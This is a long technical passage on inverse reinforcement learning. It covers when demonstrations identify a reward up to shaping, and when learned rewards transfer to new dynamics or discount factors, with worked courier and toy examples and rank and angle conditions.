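With v in place of V, the square bracket becomes λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The action probabilities sum to one, so the right-hand side reduces to v(s). Hence v is the value function, and the optimal policy for r is π. Conversely, every compatible reward has some value function and so appears in the formula. The compatible rewards are therefore exactly

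$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a], \qquad v \text{ arbitrary}$$

Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. Any two compatible rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ equal to minus the difference between their v functions. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the same result in 2002, for agents whose choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that affects them.

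For the courier with λ = 1, the motorway's share of 83 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 1.6, which is exactly the difference in value between the two roads. The observer learns this difference but not how much of it comes from the toll booth, the jams or the back road. Setting v to zero assigns the whole difference to the choice of road, with a reward of −0.18 for taking the motorway, −1.78 for taking the back road and nothing for the driving. This is the log-probability reward that Xu and colleagues used to start their algorithm. It fits the courier's behaviour perfectly. But once roadworks cause jams on half of all days, a courier retrained on this reward still takes the motorway 83 per cent of the time, whereas under the courier's own reward that would happen on about one trip in 670.

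### Where the ambiguity does no harm

The choice of v does not matter in the original environment, because shaping does not change the difference in value between any two policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an observer who only wants to compare policies on the existing roads can therefore use the log-probability reward and stop after behavioural cloning.

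The same reasoning covers some changes to the task. If the council closes the motorway, the courier has fewer policies to choose from, but the comparisons among the rest still hold. A known amount can also be added to the reward, because it shifts each comparison equally under every compatible reward. Suppose the delay at the toll booth rises from two minutes to five. The motorway is then worth −19.4 and the alternative −18 under the courier's own reward, compared with −3.18 and −1.78 under the log-probability reward. The difference is −1.4 in both cases, so the motorway's predicted share falls to 20 per cent under either reward.

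Economists often want predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe an example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of the Danish car market under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used it to simulate lower taxes. A tax cut is partly a known change in payoffs, which is safe. If it also changes how quickly cars lose their resale value, it changes the dynamics, and then the choice of v matters.

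### Demonstrators without noise, and states nobody visits

Cao and colleagues' formula depends on the demonstrator taking every action sometimes. Without regularisation, an action that the demonstrator never takes has probability zero, and its logarithm carries no information about how bad the action is. The compatible rewards become

$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a] - c(s,a)$$

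where c is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the others. The frequencies had fixed c at −λ log π(a|s). Now each untaken action brings its own unknown. If the demonstrator takes one action per state, the unknowns number n + n(k − 1) = nk, as many as the reward has entries. Behaviour then reveals only the direction of each preference and not its strength.

In practice the loss is gradual. With λ = 0.1 instead of 1, the courier's log-odds rise to 16, and the courier takes the back road about once in nine million trips. An observer with unlimited data could still recover the reward difference of 1.6, but no delivery firm would have enough records to do so. Using the formula also requires knowing λ. Doubling both λ and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer who does not know λ can learn the reward only up to scale.

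Noise in the demonstrator's behaviour does not help identify rewards in states the demonstrator cannot reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory from finite tables to continuous states and actions. In the general form of the theory, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in states the demonstrator never visits. Those arbitrary changes have no effect until a new route or starting point makes the unvisited states reachable.

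The same paper proves that, for rewards built from known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, which is a fast rate. But the error measure counts each direction of change in the weights by how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour. A change that leaves behaviour the same adds nothing to this measure, so the theorem allows any amount of error in the part of the reward that behaviour cannot reveal.

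### Two destinations change places

The following example is ours. An agent starts at s₀, goes left to A or right to B, and then stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent's own reward is 1 for going right at s₀ and 0 for everything else.

Shaping this reward with a potential of 5 at A and 0 elsewhere adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for going left and leaves the reward for going right at 1. Each step spent at A then gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the discounted total of these steps, measured from the start, is −4.5. So going left is worth 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 and going right is worth 1, as before. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with λ = 1 goes right 73 per cent of the time under either reward.

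Suppose someone then swaps the destinations, so that left leads to B and right leads to A, while each reward keeps its value for every state and action.

| Reward | Destinations | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Original | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | Original | 0 | 1 |
| Own | Swapped | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | Swapped | 4.5 | −3.5 |

Under the shaped reward, going left still gives 4.5 but no longer leads to the penalties at A. Going right gives 1 and then incurs all of those penalties. A retrained agent therefore goes left and scores 0 instead of 1 under the demonstrator's own reward. With the entropy bonus, it goes right only about once in 3,000 attempts. Any potential at A above 5/9, not just 5, reverses the preference after the swap, and the demonstrations fit all of these potentials equally well.

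The failure depends on how the observer records the reward. In the original environment, the 4.5 was given for arriving at A, but a reward that depends only on state and action assigns it to going left. Suppose instead that the reward also depends on the next state s′, with the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). After the swap, going left leads to B and gains nothing. Going right gives 1 plus 4.5 for arriving at A, and the later penalties cancel the 4.5. The totals are again 0 and 1. In this form, shaping cancels along every route, so it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

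Allowing the reward to depend on s′ introduces a different ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. Behaviour depends only on the average reward of an action over its possible next states, so moving reward between those states doesn't change behaviour as long as the average stays the same. In the example, going left never led to B during the demonstrations. A reward of 100 for going left and arriving at B would have had no effect then, but would outweigh the other rewards after the swap.

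The same problem arises in the courier example, where there are no unseen outcomes. If we add a bonus of 20 for choosing the motorway and meeting a jam, and a penalty of 5 for choosing it and finding it clear, the two average to zero when there are jams on one day in five. When there are jams on half of all days, they add 7.5 on average. This raises the motorway's average reward from −24.5 to −17, above the back road's −18, so the retrained courier takes the motorway despite the roadworks.

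### Why nothing guarantees transfer

Skalse and Abate conclude that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless when an agent uses the learned reward in the environment where the observer learned it, but that the reward may not transfer to a new environment. They assume finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. Their analysis of ambiguity also assumes that the observer has unlimited data from a demonstrator who follows the assumed model exactly. These assumptions make the observer's task easier, but allowing the reward to be any function of state, action and next state makes it harder.

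In this setting, the policy of an entropy-regularised demonstrator provably determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who applies the exponential rule to the ordinary optimal values, which exclude future entropy bonuses. Shaping depends on the discount factor and redistribution depends on the dynamics, so changing either the discount factor or the dynamics can make a harmless difference between rewards harmful, as two short constructions show.

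Suppose the new dynamics differ from the old for some action a* in some state s*, where the agent also has another action. Two different probability distributions cannot be multiples of each other, so some bonus on the next state averages 0 under the old dynamics and 1 under the new. If we add c times this bonus to the demonstrator's own reward whenever the agent takes a* in s*, expected reward in the old environment stays the same for every c, but in the new one it changes by c each time the agent takes the action. A retrained agent therefore seeks out s* to take a* if c is large and positive, and avoids taking a* there if c is large and negative. The demonstrations fit both rewards equally well, but unless the two resulting policies are equally good under the demonstrator's own reward, at least one of them is suboptimal.

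For the discount factor, suppose the observer learned the reward with γ and the new agent uses γ′. The shaping terms then no longer cancel. Their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma'^{\,t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The first term is a constant. The second acts as an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) every time the agent arrives in a state s′. Φ can be any function, so this extra reward can be too, and a large enough Φ outweighs the original reward. The construction assumes only that the agent's actions affect where it goes. Including the next state in the reward does not help here. In the example with A and B, with the original destinations, going right is better under the original reward for every discount factor, but going left is better under the shaped reward once the factor falls below 0.875.

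Skalse and Abate also define a distance between rewards to quantify the harm. To compute it, they remove shaping and redistribution from each reward, rescale what remains to a standard size, and take half the gap between the results, which gives a number from 0 to 1. They prove that the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other is low if and only if the distance between them is small. The distance depends on the environment. In the original environment, all rewards compatible with an entropy-regularised policy are at distance 0 from each other. In the new one, a reward with a very large positive c and one with a very large negative c point in nearly opposite directions, so their distance approaches 1.

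In principle, even a tiny change in the dynamics is enough. But a smaller change requires a larger bonus, so limiting the size of rewards also limits the damage. The constructions prove that some compatible rewards are bad, but not that an algorithm will pick one.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the situation less starkly. One environment leaves the reward undetermined in a particular set of directions, and a learned reward transfers to new dynamics if what can be identified from the two environments overlaps enough. In the example with A and B, v has three free values, one for each state. Swapping the destinations does no harm if v is the same at A and B, so only one of the three degrees of freedom, the difference between v(A) and v(B), can reverse the preference.

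### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state. A potential can then go unnoticed only if it adds the same amount for every action in a given state, which requires the expected potential of the next state not to depend on the action. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only potentials with this property.

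When the dynamics are deterministic, the condition is easy to check. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state. A potential that the observer cannot detect must have the same value at linked states. If chains of linked pairs connect all the states, the potential must be constant, and the observer can recover the reward. When transitions involve chance, the same test works if each state has enough actions with sufficiently different outcomes. Otherwise two different distributions over next states can share the same average potential.

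The test can fail in ordinary environments. For example, a shift worker's states might alternate between day and night, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 1 from that of every night state does not change the worker's choices, because the discounted loss each night cancels the gain from the day before. If a new rota allows two day shifts in a row, the original and modified rewards are no longer equivalent.

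Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, builds in the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. It learns a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to capture the reward and h the shaping. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly, the score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. The observer could have estimated these directly from the choices, so the adversarial training adds no information about the reward. The restriction that g cannot depend on the action separates g from h, provided the dynamics are deterministic and linked states cover the whole environment. If g can depend on the action, any amount of shaping can move from h into g without affecting the fit.

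If the assumption is true and the states are linked, the recovered reward works under any dynamics and any discount factor. If the assumption is false, the observer may be unable to tell from the demonstrations. In the example with A and B, the demonstrator's own reward is for the act of going right, but a state-only reward of 1/9 per step at B explains the same behaviour perfectly, since the steps at B are worth 1 in total. The demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish an agent that likes going right from one that likes being at B. After the swap, the state-only reward sends the agent left, towards B, while the demonstrator's own reward still favours going right.

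Cao and colleagues do provide a check. A state-only reward can explain a policy only if a single function v satisfies

$$\lambda\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)\big] = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a_0]\big)$$

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed reference action. With many actions, this gives far more equations than unknowns, so most action-dependent rewards would fail. In the example, there is one equation for one unknown difference, and it always has a solution. A third action that also led to B would make the check useful: if the demonstrator took it less often than going right, no state-only reward could explain why.

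### Fixing one reward in every state

Economists usually allow rewards to depend on actions and instead fix one reward in each state by assumption. They choose an anchor action a_s whose reward they treat as known, often zero for doing nothing. This supplies n equations for the n unknowns. Applying the formula for compatible rewards to the anchor action gives

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s]$$

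V is the only unknown in the equation, which has exactly one solution because of discounting. Once V is known, the formula gives the reward for every other action.

The method is easiest to understand when the anchor action is leaving for good. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), in which readers can stop at any point and receive nothing further. The value of stopping is then zero, and the equation reduces to V(s) = −λ log π(stop|s). With λ = 1, if one reader in twenty stops at an episode, the value of being at that point in the story is log 20, or about 3. Comparing this value between consecutive episodes separates readers' enjoyment of an episode from their wish to find out what follows.

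Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit which preferences over actions the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly but can predict wrongly in a new environment. Both are right. The anchor is a convention, like the zero point of a temperature scale, as long as the dynamics and discounting stay the same. If they change, it becomes a factual claim that cannot be tested using the original behaviour.

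In the example with A and B, the learned reward depends heavily on the rewards the observer assumes. If the observer correctly sets the reward to zero for going left, staying at A and staying at B, the equations return a reward of 1 for going right. If the observer instead wrongly believes that staying at A has a reward of −0.5 per step, the equations return −3.5 for going right, and the fit is still exact. With the destinations swapped, going left has a value of 0 and going right a value of −8 under this second reward, so the agent wrongly goes left.

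*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea beyond a single anchor action. The observer fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$$

where μ is a chosen set of weights that sum to one and g is a specified function. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor method, and equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. For any such choice, the paper proves that exactly one compatible reward satisfies the constraint, and shows how to compute it. With λ = 1, the observer first estimates the policy, then works out the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking each action and following μ afterwards, using log π(a|s) − g(s) as the reward. The answer is

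$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a') + g(s)$$

The most useful version bases the normalisation on data instead of an assumption. Suppose a hospital has recorded patients' outcomes as well as doctors' choices, and the average outcome of a treatment measures its reward. Then g is the average outcome in each state, and the weights μ are the doctors' own choice probabilities. This requires outcome data, and the observer must believe that the recorded outcomes are what the doctors care about.

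Other methods choose one of the rewards compatible with the behaviour for mathematical convenience. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares solution, which gives the estimation problem a unique target and makes it possible to prove how quickly estimates approach it. But that target need not be the demonstrator's own reward, and more data only brings the estimate closer to the target.

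### Watching a demonstrator run out of time

A known deadline can also reveal the reward, because an agent with one move left chooses based only on immediate reward. In the example with A and B, the two rewards produce the same behaviour over an endless horizon. But with one move left, an agent at s₀ goes right 73 per cent of the time under its own reward and only 3 per cent under the shaped one.

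Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who sees the policy at every stage before a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same over time, the demonstrator must be able to reach every state by the last decision, and its actions must vary enough in how much time they lead it to spend in each state. The example fails the second requirement because the agent cannot return to s₀. Adding a third action, waiting at s₀, would fix this, and two decisions would then suffice to recover the whole reward table up to a constant. The observer must also know the deadline and any final reward, and must watch many episodes, because each one contains only one choice at each distance from the end.

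## Proofs about several environments: when a learned reward transfers

An observer who has watched the courier only on the usual roads cannot tell how much the courier minds jams, but can work it out by also watching during the roadworks, when jams occur on half of all days. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the courier's log-odds of taking the motorway are 1.6 on the usual roads and −6.5 during the roadworks. The motorway's expected reward falls linearly with the probability p of a jam, so these two observations fix the log-odds at 7 − 27p. The slope of −27 is 0.9 times the difference in reward between a jam and a clear run, so the reward for a jam must be 30 lower, which matches the difference in minutes. The formula also predicts the courier's choices at every other jam rate.

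The second set of trips also rules out the log-probability reward, which fitted the first set perfectly. In general, behaviour in one environment determines an entropy-regularised demonstrator's reward up to shaping terms of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s, a]. The expectation depends on the dynamics, so each environment has its own set of these terms. If the same reward drives the behaviour in two environments, a candidate that fits both must differ from it by a shaping term in both sets. In the courier's case, v must take the same value on the clear motorway and the jammed one, so shaping can no longer remove the penalty for a jam. The candidate can always differ by a constant, because a constant v adds the same amount to every reward in any environment.

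### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Their condition covers all possible pairs of functions v, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on a single matrix:

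$$\mathrm{rank}\,\big[\,E-\gamma P_0,\;\; E-\gamma P_1\,\big] = 2|S|-1$$

|S| is the number of states, and E, P₀ and P₁ each have one row for every state-action pair and one column for every state. Each row of P₀ contains the probabilities of the next state under the first dynamics, and P₁ does the same for the second. Each row of E has a 1 in the column of the current state and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying E − γP₀ by a column of values v therefore gives the shaping terms for the first environment. The square brackets place the two matrices side by side, and the rank is the maximum number of linearly independent columns among the resulting 2|S|.

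A shaping term that belongs to both sets can be written as both (E − γP₀)v and (E − γP₁)w, which gives a linear dependence among the columns of the two matrices taken together. Constants always give one such dependence, so the combined rank is at most 2|S| − 1. The rank equals 2|S| − 1 if and only if the only remaining ambiguity in the reward is an additive constant.

The earlier example in which destinations A and B swap places is small enough to test by hand. The table also includes a variant of the swapped environment, in which an agent at A can return to s₀ by going right. Each entry lists the row's numbers for s₀, A and B.

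| State and action | Original | Swapped | Swapped, with a way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, left | (1, −0.9, 0) | (1, 0, −0.9) | (1, 0, −0.9) |
| s₀, right | (1, 0, −0.9) | (1, −0.9, 0) | (1, −0.9, 0) |
| A, left | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) |
| A, right | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) | (−0.9, 1, 0) |
| B, either action | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) |

With three states, the condition requires a rank of 5. The original and swapped environments together have only four different rows, so their rank is 4 and the condition fails. Observing both environments forces v(A) and v(B) to be equal, which removes the potential that made the retrained agent go the wrong way in the earlier example. But the observer can still add any constant to the rewards for both actions at s₀, since the agent leaves s₀ immediately whatever it chooses.

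That leftover ambiguity matters if the agent can stay at s₀. Suppose the road to the right loops back to s₀ in a third environment. The agent's own reward is 1 for going right, so going right forever is worth 10. A recovered reward that subtracts 2 from both actions at s₀ still fits both demonstrators, but it makes going right forever worth −10 and going left worth −2. The retrained agent therefore goes left and scores 0 under the original agent's own reward.

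When the demonstrator can return from A, the rank is 5 and the ambiguity disappears. At A, the demonstrator now chooses between staying and returning, and how often it chooses each shows how much it values being at s₀.

The test often succeeds in larger environments. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. The test also succeeded on a 100-cell grid where the two demonstrators differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one (20 per cent of the time for one and 40 per cent for the other).

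### Demonstrators with different patience

The two demonstrators can also share an environment if they discount the future differently. On the usual roads, the courier's log-odds of taking the motorway are −2 + 4γ. A courier with γ = 0.9 has log-odds of 1.6, and one with γ = 0.4 has log-odds of −0.4 and so takes the motorway 40 per cent of the time. An observer who knows both discount factors can work out the intercept, which is the two-minute delay at the toll booth, and the slope, which is the four minutes saved, on average, afterwards. From one courier alone, the observer could learn only the combined effect of the delay and the saving.

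Cao and colleagues proved that two distinct discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues worked out exactly when they do. A shaping term that survives both discount factors must satisfy

$$v - \gamma_1 T_a v = w - \gamma_2 T_a w \quad\text{for every action } a$$

where T_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. Rearranging gives v − w = T_a(γ₁v − γ₂w). The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected next value of γ₁v − γ₂w cannot depend on it either. If only constants have this property, then v is constant too. This is the same condition under which a single demonstrator reveals a state-only reward, but here the reward may depend on the action. The example with A and B fails it, because actions make no difference once the agent has left s₀.

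If the aim is only to predict behaviour at a third discount factor, a weaker condition is enough. Rolland and colleagues prove that one action's transition matrix commuting with all the others is sufficient, meaning that the order in which the agent takes that action and any other does not affect where it is likely to end up. An action that leaves the agent where it is, such as waiting, always meets this condition.

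All of this assumes that the observer knows the discount factors. Suppose the observer of the two couriers wrongly believes that the less patient one has γ = 0.65 instead of 0.4. A line still fits the same two observations perfectly, but it is now −5.6 + 8γ, so the toll booth seems to take 5.6 minutes and the motorway to save eight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a toy domain. With two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid had a reward that reproduced both policies, and about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full set of demonstrators in each domain, only the true discount factors could reproduce the behaviour.

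### Transfer to one particular environment

Recovering the reward up to a constant is more than many applications need. The courier's trips at two jam rates don't reveal how the cost divides between the toll booth and the back road, for example, yet they predict behaviour at any third jam rate. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for this kind of case. Every reward that fits the two demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if every shaping term that survives the first two is also a shaping term in the third. In terms of matrices,

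$$\mathrm{rank}\begin{bmatrix} M_1 & M_2\end{bmatrix} = \mathrm{rank}\begin{bmatrix} M_1 & M_2 & 0\\ M_1 & 0 & M_3\end{bmatrix} - |S|$$

where M_i = E − γ_iP_i for environment i. Put another way, watching a third demonstrator in the new environment would teach the observer nothing more about the reward.

This condition is especially useful when the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A courier may enjoy sunny days, but this never affects their choices, because no choice brings more sunshine. Adding any function of the weather to the reward therefore leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment where the agent cannot influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward in such cases, even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments.

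They tested the weaker condition on a grid where the wind pushes the agent an extra step in a random direction. The environment has 400 states, including the wind direction. Four demonstrators with different wind distributions were not enough to determine the reward, but a policy retrained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind distribution. Adding more demonstrators did not help, possibly because the wind has only a limited number of directions.

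An investment model from economics gave a similar result. A firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons beyond its control. With two levels of volatility, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification, but the condition for transfer to a third, much higher level still held. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and investment. Under this assumption, the same two demonstrators determined the weights exactly. The extra information came from the assumption, which the firm's behaviour in these two settings did not establish.

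### A reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition gives a yes or no answer, on the assumption that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, an observer can only find a reward under which the demonstrators are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define transfer with a margin of error. A recovered reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if

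$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_P\big(\pi_P(\hat r),\, r\big) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } P \text{ in the set}$$

where r is the demonstrators' own reward, π_P(r̂) is the policy that results from retraining on r̂ under dynamics P, and the values include the entropy bonus. One ε must cover the whole set, so a single bad environment is enough to violate the definition.

They show with a tiny example that the rank condition does not guarantee a small ε. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the entropy bonus has weight 1, and an agent starts in either state with equal probability. The demonstrator's own reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. The recovered reward is the negative of this, so it penalises state 1.

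- Under the first dynamics, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does.
- Under the second, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises the probability by a small amount β.

In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. It chooses at random under both rewards, so the recovered reward fits the demonstrator perfectly. In the second, the actions differ only slightly. With β = 0.01, we calculate that the demonstrator takes action 1 in state 0 about 50.2 per cent of the time, whereas under the recovered reward the figure would be 49.8 per cent. Telling these apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about 130,000 observed choices in state 0. The rank condition still holds for every β above zero, because someone who knew the policies exactly could detect even the smallest difference.

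In the third environment, the agent's choice matters a great deal. An agent in state 0 stays there if it takes action 0 and moves to state 1 if it takes action 1, and state 1 is permanent. Under its own reward, the agent should leave state 0 on about 79 per cent of steps. Retrained on the recovered reward, it leaves on about 4 per cent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the resulting loss at about 4.81, out of a best possible value of about 16.2. (Their formula for the third dynamics appears to contain a misprint that swaps two states. Taken literally it gives a loss of about 1.14, while the version described here gives 4.81.)

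In practice, the observer's knowledge of the dynamics is also imperfect, and even a tiny error in a matrix can change its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore suggest checking the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to losing rank. If this value is large enough relative to the error in the estimated dynamics, the rank condition also holds for the true dynamics.

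### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments by the principal angles between their sets of shaping terms. A reward is a list of |S||A| numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with |S||A| dimensions. Each environment's shaping terms form a flat surface of dimension |S| through the origin of that space. The first principal angle between two such surfaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair that gave the first, and so on.

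Every environment's surface includes the constants, so the first angle is always zero. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle is above zero, and the size of that angle gives information that the rank condition does not. In the two-state example, we calculate that the second angle is about a third of a degree when β = 0.01 and about 36 degrees at the largest permitted β, 0.75. Environments with very different transition probabilities can still have a second angle of zero. With β = 0, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, but actions have no effect in either, so the same potentials go undetected in both.

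The guarantee for two demonstrators follows in three steps.

1. If a demonstrator is nearly optimal for the recovered reward, then the recovered reward is close to the own reward, apart from a shaping term in that demonstrator's environment. The recovered reward therefore lies in a narrow strip around the own reward.
2. The second demonstrator gives another strip. Where two strips cross at a wide angle, the overlap is compact. Where they are almost parallel, the overlap is long, and it can include rewards far from the demonstrators' own.
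3. The distance between two rewards, ignoring constants, limits how much an agent can lose in any environment by optimising one in place of the other.

If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, these steps make it ε-transferable to all possible dynamics, with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where θ₂ is the second principal angle. The constants η and σ describe how strongly the entropy bonus ties behaviour to rewards. Dividing by the squared sine multiplies the fitting error by about 100,000 when β = 0.01 in the two-state example, but only by about 11 when β = 0.75.

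With more than two demonstrators, the same bound holds for the pair of environments with the largest second angle. Using only that pair may waste information, because three environments together can resolve an ambiguity that no pair can.

With a single demonstrator, the guarantee covers only similar environments. The loss under new dynamics P is at most

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\Big\}$$

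where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the permitted class and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second. The role of D agrees with the earlier finding that a small change in dynamics does serious damage only if rewards can be large.

These guarantees are more useful for comparing environments than for predicting losses. For ordinary entropy regularisation, the constants contain a factor that grows exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, rewards of size up to 1, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the product of just two of the factors is about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case. The constants also grow as the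 demonstrator becomes less random, because rare actions then provide less information.

To find a suitable reward, the algorithm runs the double loop with a separate learner in each environment and one shared reward. Each learner computes a nearly optimal response, and the algorithm returns the average of the rewards from all rounds, the same kind of average that made the demonstrator nearly optimal in the single-environment game. With K demonstrators, the algorithm needs on the order of K/ε̂² demonstrations from each.

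They tested it on a six-by-six grid with two simulated demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The wind blew the agent an extra step with a probability between 0.01 and 1, and the number of demonstrations ranged from a thousand to a million. They retrained on the recovered reward in a strong south wind, and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before. As the wind strengthened, the angle between the demonstrators' environments increased and the recovered reward transferred better. More demonstrations also brought the recovered reward closer to the demonstrators' own. These results support using the angle to measure how informative a pair of environments is, at least when the demonstrators follow the assumed behavioural model exactly.

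### Choosing where to watch

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, an observer who can choose should choose carefully. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick each environment in which a person demonstrates the task, for example by moving obstacles. After each demonstration, the learner updates a probability distribution over possible rewards. It then selects the environment that solves

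$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\mathrm{SubOpt}_P(\pi, r)\big]$$

where the expectation is over rewards drawn from that distribution. The inner minimum finds the best compromise policy for an agent that doesn't yet know the reward. The outer maximum finds the environment where even this compromise does badly, which is where the uncertainty matters most.

For instance, suppose a learner thinks the courier is equally likely to want to save time or to burn fuel. On the usual roads, the motorway is optimal for both aims, so the best policy has no expected loss and watching another trip there would be pointless. During the roadworks, the two aims favour different roads. The best policy is then always to take the back road, but its expected loss is about 2.9, so the learner asks to watch the courier during the roadworks.

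Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method using mazes with three goals and some lava squares. In a fixed maze, a person always walks to the nearest goal, so the data never include the other two. By changing the maze after each demonstration, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava within three rounds. They also prove that if the expected loss reaches zero in every available environment, the average of the remaining candidate rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them. They do not prove how many demonstrations this takes.

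*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives such a guarantee with a different selection rule. It assumes that the set of available dynamics is finite, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a degree of randomness the observer knows. The observer wants the recovered reward to work well under the worst of the available dynamics.

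The rule depends on how much information a demonstration gives about each possible change in the reward weights. A demonstration is informative about a change if the change would noticeably alter the optimal behaviour under the same dynamics. When jams occur on half of all days, the courier almost never takes the motorway, and a slightly different penalty for jams would barely change its choices. When jams occur on 26 per cent of days, the courier takes the two roads equally often, and each trip gives about 45 times as much information about the penalty as in the first case.

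Let ℋ_P be the matrix that records this information for dynamics P, and let ℋ_k be the sum of the matrices for the k choices made so far. The information gain of P is

$$g_k(P) = \max_{v}\;\frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, v}$$

where v ranges over the changes in the weights that at least one of the available dynamics can reveal. The gain is large if P offers a lot of information about something that the observer still knows little about. The paper proves that, once the estimate is reasonably accurate, the loss from using the current reward under P is at most proportional to this gain. The dynamics with the highest gain therefore have both the weakest guarantee and the most to teach.

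The information matrices depend on the reward the observer is trying to learn, so the method has two phases. During the warm-up, the observer watches the demonstrator under each of the available dynamics in turn, which requires no estimate of the reward. In the active phase, it uses its current estimate to calculate the gains, picks the dynamics with the highest gain, watches the demonstrator again and updates the estimate.

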